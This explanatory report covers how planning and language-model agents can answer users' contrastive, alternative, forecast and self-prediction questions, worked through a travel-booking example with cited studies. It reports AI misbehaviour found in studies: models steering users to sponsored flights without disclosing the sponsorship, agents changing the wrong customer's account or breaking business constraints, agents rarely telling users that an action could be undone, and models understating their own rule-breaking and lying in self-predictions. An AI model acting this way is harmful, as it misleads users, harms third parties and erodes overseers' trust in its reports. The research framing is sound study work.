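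The same applies to the travel program. If it picked the train because the train was cheapest, the true answer to "Why not the flight?" is that the flight costs €50 more. A user who cares most about arriving early would prefer the flight, and a user who expects the meeting to move might care mainly about the refund.

The figures show how strong these preferences would have to be. Let *v* be what each minute of earlier arrival is worth to the user, in euros, and *r* what the right to a refund is worth. The flight is the better choice if

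50*v* + *r* > 50.

If the right to a refund is worth nothing to the user, the flight is the better choice only when *v* is above €1 a minute, or €60 an hour. If arriving early is worth nothing, because the user would just sit in a lobby until 14:00, the flight is better only when the right to a refund is worth more than €50. Its value depends on how likely the user is to cancel, which has to be forecast.

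The system usually doesn't have the values of *v* or *r*, so it should report the differences in price, arrival and refund separately instead of combining them into one score. It should also name the measure it used to choose. It should describe the flight as arriving 50 minutes earlier, not as 50 minutes shorter, because the two tickets' departure times aren't known here.

Krarup and colleagues observe that plans often disappoint because the planner uses a different measure of quality from the user's. By default, their planner minimises a plan's total duration. Users can partly make up for a missing measure by adding constraints, such as forbidding early departures when the planner has no measure of a comfortable morning. If a preference is too vague to express as a constraint, the user has to look at several plans and judge them.

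People seem to find the differences between plans more useful when the system points them out. In a second study by Krarup and colleagues, 20 volunteers questioned the warehouse plan. Half saw the old and new plans side by side with the changes highlighted and the costs compared, and the other half saw both plans without this help. Median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. The groups were small, and people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. Some participants in the first group also wanted to know why an action had been chosen, which isn't always clear from two plans and their costs.

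### When the user names no alternative

The simplest way to find an alternative is to forbid what the system chose and plan again. This also suits the most common type of question in Krarup and colleagues' study, in which people asked why an action was in the plan without naming a replacement. Repeating the step produces more alternatives.

The next-best plan this method finds is often almost the same as the first. If the program forbids the €90 train ticket, it may find the same seat on another booking site. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) describes this fault in an earlier method, which sometimes returned plans that used different actions to do the same thing.

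The scenes that Besch and Gerstenberg used to study unstated foils included alternatives with a different method, action, actor or object, or with no action at all. A builder can use these as a checklist. For the travel program, the alternatives could include another fare on the same train, a flight, the user buying the ticket, a ticket for another day, and not travelling. A planner will tend to miss the last one because it searches only for plans that reach the goal it was given. If the user could join the meeting by video, the goal of being there in person was too narrow.

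Researchers on diverse planning study how to produce several plans that really differ. According to *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026), this is useful because some preferences are hard to build into a planning problem and a single plan may prove difficult to carry out. *Polyscene* (2026) defines the general task as choosing a set *S* of at most *k* plans that reach the goal, each with a cost of no more than *c*, so that a diversity score *λ(S)* is as high as possible or at least reaches a chosen threshold. In one common approach, the planner first generates many plans, and a second program then picks a varied few, either by grouping similar plans together or by repeatedly adding the plan that contributes most to the score.

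A builder has to define *λ*. *From Stories to Cities to Games* describes one option, which is to count distinct behaviours, with the builder specifying which features make two behaviours different. To see what depends on this choice, suppose a wider search finds two more train tickets.

| Ticket | Price | Arrival | Refundable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | €90 | 13:10 | No |
| Earlier train | €95 | 12:40 | No |
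| Train, flexible fare | €125 | 13:10 | Yes |
| Flight | €140 | 12:20 | Yes |

The program may show three tickets (*k* = 3) costing up to €150 each (*c* = 150). If a behaviour is a combination of transport and refundability, the highest possible score is 3, which the program reaches by showing the flight, the flexible fare and one of the two non-refundable trains. If it keeps the train it has already chosen, the user never sees the other one, which counts as the same behaviour but arrives 30 minutes sooner for €5 more. That train could be the best of the four tickets for someone who mainly wants to arrive early.

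If only refundability counts as a difference, the €90 train and the flexible fare already get the highest score, and the flight may not appear. A price limit of €100 removes both refundable tickets. Each list is a reasonable answer to "What else could you do?", but they would lead users to different choices. It therefore makes sense for the program to let the user set the price limit and say which differences matter, and to state how many other options it found.

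### How the choice of options can steer the user

A system can also favour an option on purpose. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments by Wu and colleagues in which a language model acts as a booking assistant for a flight site with sponsors. A user asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the model received two flights with comparable schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. Its instructions mentioned the sponsorship.

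Ten models with publicly available weights recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 trials. The rate ranged from 17% for one small model to 81% for another. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1.0%. For two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it fell from 53.0% to zero.

Naming an alternative didn't fully protect users. In another experiment the user asked to book the cheaper flight, and the ten models still brought up the sponsored one in 42% of trials. In about 72% of those cases, they failed to make the sponsorship clear.

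The exact rates depend on how another language model classified the replies. In an early version of the test, that model reached its length limit before giving a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. Most of the tested models are small or old, so current flagship models may behave differently. The drop after the request for a table is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

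A builder can supply the table without waiting for users to ask. The result suggests that a neutral table counteracts a biased recommendation, but because the experiment gave the model both flights, it can't show what happens when the bias affects which options get into the table. To guard against that, the program that selects the options should follow fixed rules and have no access to information about sponsors. Any option included because someone paid for it should be labelled.

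### Agents that store their options

Agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI agents) can find alternatives without a new search because their programmers have already written the options into a goal-plan tree. Each goal branches into smaller goals or actions, and the agent must either complete all the branches or choose one. Winikoff developed a method for answering contrastive questions from such a tree.

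In his main example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from a kitchen, which requires a staff card. It can get better coffee from a colleague's office, but only if she is in, or it can pay for good coffee at a shop. The agent takes its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you take your own card?" has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
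- a staff card was available;
- the colleague was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a borrowed one;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Suppose the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of borrowing one. The method finds the point in the tree where these two options separate and drops everything above it, since borrowing a card would also have led to kitchen coffee. The remaining explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

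If the user doesn't name a foil, the method collects every valid foil, works out the answer for each and combines them. Borrowing a card, going to the office and going to the shop are all valid foils here, and combining their answers restores all six parts. The shorter explanation therefore depends on knowing which foil the user has in mind.

The list of valid foils also answers "What else could you do?", though some of them may not have been possible. Under Winikoff's definition, an option qualifies by its position in the tree even if its conditions don't hold, so going to the office is on the list even when the colleague is out. An agent that answers from this list should first remove the options whose conditions fail, or explain why they are unavailable.

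To measure the effect on length, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and each of its valid foils. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant, so the difference in length grows as agents become more complex.

### Do people prefer the shorter answer?

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people. He kept 104 of 161 responses after removing participants who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Each participant read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions for each scenario.

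Participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. The groups didn't differ in how they rated the quality of the explanations or the amount of detail.

In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full version, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. This answers "Why use the spatula rather than toss the pancake?" But someone watching might have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. The method had removed the reason, which was that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that this kind of mismatch explains the result and recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

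Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. Median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17. Participants who received contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in two of the six scenarios, and felt they understood it better in one. That single result on understanding could easily be chance, because the six scenarios were tested separately.

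Neither kind of explanation was clearly better than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who received no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received the full explanation. Winikoff speculates that long or complicated explanations lower confidence. The systems in the study behaved sensibly, so higher trust was appropriate, but the same explanations might also raise trust in a system that was making mistakes. The study measured how well people felt they understood the system, not whether they could predict what it would do or choose a better option.

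### Checking what a language-model agent offers

Many language-model agents don't have a planning problem or a goal-plan tree. When a user asks such an agent what else it could do, it can produce a convincing list without looking anything up. The list may include options the agent never compared with its choice, and options it can't carry out, such as booking a train that doesn't run that day.

An option the agent finds only after being asked can still help someone decide what to do next, but the agent would mislead them by claiming to have considered it earlier. The agent should therefore check any such claim against its record of searches and comparisons, and label each option as "compared before choosing" or "found after you asked".

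Something other than the language model needs to check whether an alternative is feasible. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system in which language models translate between the user and a planner. The language models identify the user's goal or type of question, and the planning side works out the answer. The questions the user can ask depend on whether the planner can meet all the goals the user insists on. If it can, the user may ask what would happen if the plan also had to meet a goal it currently leaves out. If it can't, the user may ask why the task is unsolvable or how to make it solvable, which involves conflicts between goals. The language model therefore doesn't have to invent options, but it can still misread the question. If the system repeated the question back in the form sent to the planner, the user could catch the mistake.

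*Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* presents a planner that finds varied plans using a simulator, so it can work where nobody has written a symbolic description of the problem. For a travel agent program, the simulator could be a test version of the booking process that goes through every step except payment. The simulator would be only as reliable as its match to the real process, so prices and availability should still come from the live source.

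A builder can combine these ideas into a check that runs on each option before the user sees it.

1. *Write the option as a specific action*, with the ticket, the price and the tool the agent would use. Drop anything too vague to write this way.
2. *Look it up in the live source*, and drop it if it doesn't exist or has sold out.
3. *Check what the action requires*, including the agent's permissions, the user's budget and any personal details.
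4. *Run the rest of the plan from there* in a planner or simulator, to see whether the user would still reach the goal.
5. *Repeat the lookup when the user picks an option*, because prices and availability may have changed.

Suppose the travel program runs on a language model, which proposes four alternatives to the train.

| Proposed option | Result of the check | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
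| Flight, €140 | On sale, arrives 12:20 | Shown as "compared before choosing" |
| Night train | No such service in the timetable | Not shown |
| Bus | On sale, arrives 16:00 | Shown only as an option that misses the meeting |
| Hire car | Available, but the program has no driving licence on file | Shown as needing the user's help |

The check can remove false options but can't find missing ones. If the language model leaves out coaches, none of the five steps will add them. The program should therefore state what it searched, for example "I searched trains and flights but not coaches." The user can then ask it to search coaches too, but wouldn't know to do so if told only that there were no other options.

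## Answering "What will happen if you do that?"

Once users have a list of options, they need a forecast of what each would lead to. In the travel example, the chance of missing the meeting is 8% with the train and 3% with the flight. Whether the lower risk is worth another €50 also depends on how bad it would be to miss the meeting.

### The €1,000 threshold

Let *m* be the cost of a missed meeting to the user, in euros. The expected cost of each option is its price plus *m* times the chance of missing the meeting:

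- train: 90 + 0.08*m*
- flight: 140 + 0.03*m*

The two are equal when 0.05*m* = 50, so the train is the better choice if *m* is below €1,000, and the flight is better if *m* is above it. If the meeting is a routine catch-up and missing it would cost €200, the train comes to €106 and the flight to €146. If missing it would cost €5,000, the train comes to €490 and the flight to €290.

The program usually can't find out *m*. If it answers only that the train is better, it has assumed that *m* is below €1,000 without telling the user. A more useful answer is "The flight is worth the extra €50 if missing the meeting would cost you more than about €1,000." To act on this, the user only needs to judge whether *m* is above or below that threshold.

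The program should also show the two risks, because the threshold is the difference in price divided by the difference in risk. The threshold would be about €1,670 if the train's risk were 6%, and about €710 if it were 10%.

The right to a refund also changes the threshold. Let *q* be the chance that the organiser cancels the meeting before the trip, and suppose the airline would then refund the whole fare. The threshold becomes

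*m* = (50 − 140*q*) / (0.05(1 − *q*)).

The threshold falls to €800 with a 10% chance of cancellation and to €550 with a 20% chance. Above about 36%, the flight has the lower expected cost whatever a missed meeting would cost. The program should therefore include the refund when it calculates the threshold.

Expected cost treats a 1% chance of losing €5,000 as equal to a certain loss of €50, which doesn't suit someone who couldn't afford to lose €5,000. Users may also leave effects on other people out of *m*, such as the time colleagues spend waiting for them. The program can list these effects next to the threshold without converting them to money.

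### Where the 8% could come from

A builder can draw on five sources for a forecast, each with different gaps.

| Source | What it covers | What it misses | Example for the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit model of actions and effects | Effects that someone wrote into the model | Effects that nobody wrote down | Paying produces a ticket and uses up €90 |
| Simulator | Knock-on effects of the rules it runs | Differences between the simulator and the real system | A test booking shows which emails the site would send |
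| Past frequencies | How often trips went wrong, whatever the cause | New circumstances and very rare events | 8 of 100 similar trips ended in a missed meeting |
| Language model | Situations that nobody has modelled | Hidden information and local rules, unless the builder supplies them | "A confirmation page will appear" |
| Dry run | The changes the program itself would make | What other people and systems do next | One charge of €90 and one calendar entry |

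An explicit model can show what a forecast depends on. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (Friedman, Goldman and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner extended to record the information sources and earlier steps behind each part of a plan. In the paper's example, either an aircraft or a ground rover can supply an image of a site, and the rover's route relies on a terrain map with a confidence of only 0.20. The system carries this figure through the plan. A step that needs several inputs gets the lowest of their confidences, while a goal that can be reached in several ways gets the highest of theirs. The user can also remove a map or vehicle and see which goals the plan would no longer reach.

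The lowest-confidence rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't produce a probability. Suppose the user will reach the meeting only if the train is on time (95%) and a taxi is waiting (97%). If the two are independent, both happen about 92% of the time, which leaves the 8% risk. The rule would report 95%, a risk of 5%, which would raise the threshold from €1,000 to €2,500.

The most faithful simulator is a copy of the real system. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) collected data by carrying out actions in isolated copies of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests and equipment. They read the results from the audit log, which records changes to the database. The copies ran the platform's real rules, so the researchers didn't have to imitate them. However, a copy of a booking site would show the charge for the train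 but not a signal failure on the line, because that happens outside the site.

Past trips do reflect signal failures, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the risk. If 8 of 100 similar trips ended in a missed meeting, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 15%. With the flight's risk fixed at 3%, the threshold could be anywhere between about €420 and €5,000. The program should state how many trips its estimate is based on. Even if none of the 100 trips had ended in a missed meeting, a true risk of up to about 3% would still be plausible.

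### Checking the percentages

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To check this, the builder saves each forecast before the program acts, adds the outcome later and groups the forecasts by stated probability.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines the errors into one number. For *N* forecasts of a yes-or-no event, it is usually

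*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *fᵢ* is the stated probability and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the program gives ten trips an 8% chance of a missed meeting and the user misses one. That trip contributes 0.92² = 0.8464 and each of the other nine contributes 0.08² = 0.0064, so the average is 0.090. Always saying 50% would score 0.25.

Beating 0.25 is easy when the event is rare. On the same ten trips, a program that always predicted 0% would score 0.100, only slightly worse than 0.090. A better comparison is a program that gives every trip the overall average. If half of the trips are by train and half by air, and the true risks are 8% and 3%, a program that always predicts 5.5% is perfectly calibrated overall. But it is useless for choosing between the two, because it makes the flight appear to cost €50 more for the same risk.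 Yet its expected Brier score is 0.0520, compared with 0.0514 for a program that gives the correct figure for each.

A builder should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of option, which takes many trips. If the true risk of missing a meeting by taking the train is 8%, there is still about a 43% chance of no missed meetings in ten trips. After 200 train trips, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 8% from 3% fairly reliably.

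### How well language models predict results

Many language-model agents work on websites, where nobody has written an explicit model of what each click does. Some of these agents use a language model as a world model. The agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the page each would lead to, and the agent picks an action based on those predictions.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tests whether a world model's description of the page it expects after an action can be used to identify the real page. A second language model receives the description and two real pages, one from that action and one from a different action at the same point, and picks the page that fits. Guessing would be right half of the time. With descriptions by GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, the second model picked the right page in 49.4% of cases. It reached 70.2% and 74.5% with descriptions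 by two existing world models for websites, and 80.8% with those by the paper's own model, whose training rewarded descriptions that told the pages apart. A model trained on the same data to reproduce the full structure of the next page scored only 47.8%, so the amount of detail in a prediction is a poor guide to its usefulness.

The predictions improved the agent's choices. GPT-4o completed 13.9% of a set of web tasks when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8% when it proposed five and picked one, and 28.5% when it also had their predicted results. Newer agents may start from a higher success rate and gain less.

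Some wrong forecasts come from missing information, which a more capable model can't fix by itself. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) presents 800 pairs of situations in Android apps where the screen and the next action are identical but the results differ. If the action is "paste", for instance, the result depends on what the user last copied, which the screen may not show. A model that receives only the screen must make the same prediction for both, so a definite prediction will be wrong for at least one. Giving the models the whole interaction history corrected only a limited share of the failures, while stating the hidden information directly corrected most of them. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) gives similar examples for desktop computers, where a saved and an unsaved file may look the same except for one character in the title bar.

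Business software has the further problem that each company sets its own rules. Nair and colleagues asked models to predict which database fields an action would change, and to what values. Their score was the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of distinct changes in the predicted and real lists combined. If a model predicts four changes, five take place and three match, the score is 3/6, or 50%.

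| What the model had to work with | Overlap with the real changes |
|---|---|
| No business rules | 10–11% |
| Rules that the agent looked up itself | 30–32% |
| The relevant rules, supplied in advance | 38–42% |

These ranges cover GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude models from early 2026. Extra training on past changes was a weak substitute for reading the rules. After such training, one smaller model reached 91.6% on systems like those in its training data but only about 41% on unfamiliar ones, even with the rules supplied. This suggests that the travel program should base forecasts about refunds on the conditions of the ticket on sale, not on what a language model has learned about train tickets in general.

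These tests all score the content of the predictions, not whether a language model's risk estimates, such as 8%, are calibrated. A builder still has to check the calibration.

### Side effects and effects on other people

An action can achieve its goal and still do harm elsewhere. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a ServiceNow system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, automatic procedures that start when certain conditions hold. In its main example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee. Each item requires a security clearance, and the employee's is high enough for both.

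1. The first assignment takes the employee above three items.
2. One workflow responds by lowering the employee's clearance by one level.
3. A second workflow responds to the lower clearance by taking away items that now require more than the employee has.

The agent receives only messages that its requests succeeded. The employee, who never gave the agent an instruction, bears the consequences and may not find out why the equipment is gone.

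Gupta and colleagues tested four models from late 2025 on 50 long tasks in this system. The models reached the goal in 22% to 38% of tasks, but did so without breaking a constraint in only 2% to 8%. Depending on the model, between about 69% and 91% of the apparent successes therefore broke a constraint. When the agents also received a list of database changes after each action, the share of tasks completed without a violation rose to between 14% and 30%. Because the agents saw the list only after acting, this result shows that seeing side effects helps agents, not that they can predict them. In a separate test of prediction, none of the models the researchers report on reached 30% accuracy.

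It therefore makes sense for a forecast to separate success at the task from the action's other effects. The travel program's user asked for a ticket, but the booking might also use up a team's travel budget, put an entry in a shared calendar and send the itinerary to an assistant. The program can find many of these effects by checking which accounts, calendars and mailing lists the booking touches, and it should name the people who would notice. If it hasn't checked for side effects, it should say so, since users may otherwise assume there are none.

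### Separating the proposer from the predictor

An agent that outputs only its chosen action leaves no forecast for anyone to check. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which one part proposes candidate actions and another predicts what each action would do but can't propose any itself. Both parts use the same kind of language model, which doesn't change during use.

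The system also learns rules of the form "if condition *C* holds, action *A* leads to result *Y*". The proposer never receives these rules. They can change the choice only by altering the predictions or by forming a short plan. In most of the test environments, a rule must hold in at least two episodes and with at least two objects before it can affect anything. If counterexamples appear later, the system narrows the rule or removes it.

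In one test in a text-based household simulation, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. A version without learned rules predicted that it could cool the mug while standing across the kitchen from the fridge. The attempt had no effect, and the agent was still stuck when it reached its limit of 50 decisions. EvoBelief had learned from cooling bread and lettuce that cooling works only at the open fridge. It predicted that trying to cool the mug from across the kitchen would have no effect, went to the fridge and finished in ten decisions.

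Across 134 household tasks, the learned rules raised success from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues also tested EvoBelief on a series of grid puzzles in which the key that opened the door changed without notice halfway through the series. In one of the two main versions of the puzzle, EvoBelief solved 62% of episodes before the change and 95% after it. In the other, it solved 78% before and 82% after. Without learned rules, it solved fewer than 2%.

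The comparison version also separated the two parts but lacked the learned rules and the experiments that test them, so these gains don't show that the separation itself is an improvement. The separation is still useful for answering questions, because a builder could run the predictor on an action the user names, such as booking the flight, even if the agent would never have proposed it. Each rule is also linked to the observations behind it, so the program could show the user the evidence for a forecast.

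The tests all took place in text environments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that settings with random effects would need statistical tests of each rule, and that costly or irreversible experiments would need risk limits or human approval. For example, a travel program shouldn't buy non-refundable tickets to find out whether the seller makes exceptions.

### Dry runs and previews

A dry run goes through an operation and lists the changes it would make without making them. The file-copying program rsync, for example, has an option that lists the files it would copy or delete. For the travel program, a dry run could show a €90 charge to a particular card, a non-refundable ticket in the user's name and a calendar entry. Because the list comes from the code that would make the booking, it doesn't rely on a language model's guess. But it covers only what that code does, so it can't show a delay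 or a colleague's reaction to the calendar entry.

Some checks that run before an action cover even less. Althoubi (*Look Before You Leap*, 2026) tested a program that examines an agent's shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system). Across 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. A valid command can still delete the wrong folder, so the user also needs the list of changes.

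A preview can go out of date before the user approves it. Althoubi also studied 640 edits to code files. When the file had since shifted by one line, edits that gave their target as a line number corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message. Edits that quoted the text they were replacing failed without corrupting the file. The travel program would make the same mistake as the line-number edits if the user approved "the second ticket in the list" and the list then changed. A builder can prevent this by tying the approval to the ticket's identifier, price and conditions, and stopping the purchase if any of them has changed.

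Some apparent previews are only predictions. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, trained a model on actions in Microsoft Office. The model describes in words what an action would change, then draws the screen that would result, so that an agent can compare actions before carrying one out. A user could easily mistake the picture for a real dry run, so a builder who displays it should label it as a prediction.

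A user can see an action before approving it and still not know what its consequences will be. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using a language-model assistant for everyday tasks, had participants approve or change the assistant's actions one step at a time. The interface showed each action, such as creating an alarm, before approval and its result afterwards. This works for an alarm, which the user can delete, but before approving an irreversible purchase the user needs to know what the result will be.

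### When the action is aimed at the wrong record

A dry run can accurately describe a change to the wrong person's booking. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied requests that could lead to this error in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations are under that name. They gave 36 agents 16 tasks of this kind, each ending in an irreversible action, and varied what the search tool returned.

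| What the search returned | Runs in which the agent acted |
|---|---|
| One reservation, when only one existed | 80% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% |
| The first of two, and a count of two | 54% |
| Both reservations | 20% |

Many agents therefore went ahead even though the search result showed another reservation. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never acted when the search result counted or listed the second reservation, but they acted in 93% to 100% of runs when the result gave no sign of it. Zhao and colleagues prove that better reasoning can't solve this last case, because an agent that sees the same information whether there are one or two reservations will act without asking equally often in both situations.

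The agents' willingness to act also depended on what the user said. In one task from a second set, a user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the folder's record showed one item. The 27 agents that reliably acted when such a claim was true acted on average 28% of the time when it was false, and 67% of the time when the user made the same request without the claim. A stated assumption seems to give the agent something to check, so a program could help by writing out the assumptions behind a forecast, such as "this is the only booking in your name".

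Zhao and colleagues then measured the harm to a third person. They took 87 tasks from a retail benchmark and added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the requester. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 older agents changed that customer's account, or used their payment method, in 23% of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about one in five. When the lookup returned both customers, the older agents did so in about 5% of conversations, but they revealed the other customer's details to the user in 39%.

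A third version of the lookup asked for a street address and returned an account only if the address matched. For truthful users who knew their street, this made both harms impossible, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as with only one customer. The researchers created the name clash deliberately, so 23% isn't an estimate of how often agents change the wrong account in practice. They also found that most existing search tools with a limit return at least ten results, so two customers with the same name would usually both appear.

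### What the user can undo

A forecast should state whether the user could reverse the action, because a mistake matters less if they can. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of operation, and the travel program would treat each one differently.

| Kind of operation | Example | What the program should tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Searching for tickets | Nothing needs undoing |
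| Reversible | Holding a seat without payment | When the hold expires |
| Compensatable: a second action makes up for the first | Buying the refundable flight | The deadline, any fee and how long the refund takes |
| Irreversible | Buying the non-refundable train ticket | The €90 is gone once the program pays |

A refund doesn't restore everything. The airline may take two weeks to return the money, and the train may sell out in the meantime. The program should also describe what the user can't get back, such as an itinerary it has already sent to a colleague.

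Sometimes even the program can't determine whether an action took effect. If it pays for the train and the connection fails before the reply arrives, the seller may or may not have issued a ticket. Trying again could buy a second non-refundable ticket, but otherwise the user might have none. The program can attach the same identifier to both requests, so that the seller's system treats the second as a repeat and charges only once. Wang tested interfaces with protections of this kind on agents from three model families. The protections reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50.0 points. He caused the failures on purpose, so these figures show how well the protections work when a failure occurs, not how often failures occur.

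An undo function can also make agents less careful. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent should act only if every assumption behind the action meets one of three conditions: the evidence confirms it, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent tells the user about it while there is still time to undo the action. They tested the third condition by giving 13 older agents a tool that could restore the original record. Agents that had previously held back acted more often when they had the tool. Of the 12 that acted after the search had counted a second record, 11 told the user about it in no more than half of the runs where they acted. The other record's owner could therefore lose a booking without anyone learning in time that it could be restored.

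The booking code can send that message automatically after every compensatable action, and a builder shouldn't leave it to the language model. The message should state what the program assumed, what it changed and the user's deadline for reversing the change.

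## Answering "What would you do if...?"

Suppose the user has chosen the train and asks the travel program, "What would you do if it were cancelled?" The program replies that it would ask the user before buying another ticket. This answer predicts the program's own behaviour rather than the railway's.

Checking a forecast takes many trips, but a builder can check a program's prediction of its own behaviour right away by presenting the program with a cancelled train and watching what it does.

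### When the program can run its own rules

The question is easy to answer if the policy is a set of rules or a small model that runs instantly. In 2010, Lim and Dey presented a toolkit for developers of context-aware applications that could produce eight types of explanation, including "What If". The user enters hypothetical inputs, and the toolkit runs the application's own decision model on them to show what the application would do. The toolkit worked with hand-written rules, decision trees and two kinds of statistical model.

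The same code produces the answer and the behaviour, so the two can differ only if the inputs differ. Suppose the travel program follows the rule "book the cheapest ticket that arrives by 13:30". If the user asks what it would do if the flight cost €80, the program copies the current inputs, changes the flight's price from €140 to €80, runs the rule and answers that it would book the flight. It should also show the inputs it left unchanged, such as the flight's arrival time, because the answer depends on them too.

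Language-model agents usually also contain ordinary code, such as a spending limit. If the payment code blocks every purchase the user hasn't approved, the program can answer "Would you buy another ticket without asking?" by reading that code instead of using the language model, which might get the answer wrong.

### Asking a language model about itself

Where the language model makes the choice, its policy is in billions of numerical weights, not in rules that someone could read. The builder can either ask the model what it would do or run it in the situation. Asking takes one short message, and is the default when a user types the question into a chat window.

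Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well such answers match behaviour. Their nine tests covered conduct such as giving in to pushback, choosing wrong exam answers for extra points, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. Each test had several conditions. In the pushback test, each condition was an exam subject, and the researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in that subject when the user disagreed. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each condition, with questions that began "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you".

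The study had twelve model entries from six companies. Six entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six came from testing Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without step-by-step reasoning.

The main score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions of a test. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model can therefore score well by identifying the situations where it is most likely to misbehave, even if all its percentages are too low. A model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores 0. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0 on the pushback test because it predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject.

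| Who made the prediction | What they had to go on | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
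| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| Nobody: the average behaviour of other models | Their measured rates in the same conditions | 0.53 |

Direct questions were almost useless, with a correlation of 0.04. Showing a model the exact items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. That difference could easily be due to chance, but if the models had useful knowledge of their own tendencies, their answers about themselves should have been clearly better than their answers about agents in general.

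Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with all the other models' behaviour. When the models could see the exact items, their answers scored 0.27 for matching their own behaviour and 0.25 for matching other models' behaviour. The researchers suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own habits.

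A generic answer would be good enough if all models behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation in behaviour was specific to each model. The share was about 4% on a test of general knowledge, where models mostly found the same subjects hard, but about 97% on a test where the model acted as an airline's customer-service agent. These figures are upper limits on what a model could know about itself, because it might have stable habits it couldn't report.

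The airline test is the closest of the nine to the travel program. The agent had a policy of about 1,300 words and access to a reservation database. A simulated customer kept demanding something the policy forbade, and the researchers counted how often the agent made a forbidden change. Direct self-predictions correlated with these rates at 0.01, and predictions from the exact items at 0.11. The average behaviour of other models, which was the best guide overall, correlated at −0.09. Each model had only seven conditions and saw only how each conversation began, so part of the problem may be that long conversations are hard to predict. Even so, a builder could not use any of these methods to learn when such an agent is likely to break its rules.

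The study detected no advantage for larger models. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' direct self-predictions scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. The study also ran the reasoning versions at low effort, and more capable models have come out since.

### A bias towards flattering answers

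Putting "you" in the question did consistently make the answers more favourable to the model than asking about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate meant misbehaviour, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate was good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory, but they had correctly predicted beforehand that self-reports would understate harmful behaviour.

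The understatement was largest on a test of whether an agent under pressure would use a tool it had been told not to use, where predicted rates were on average 42 points below measured rates. An agent's statement that it wouldn't do something therefore gives a user little assurance.

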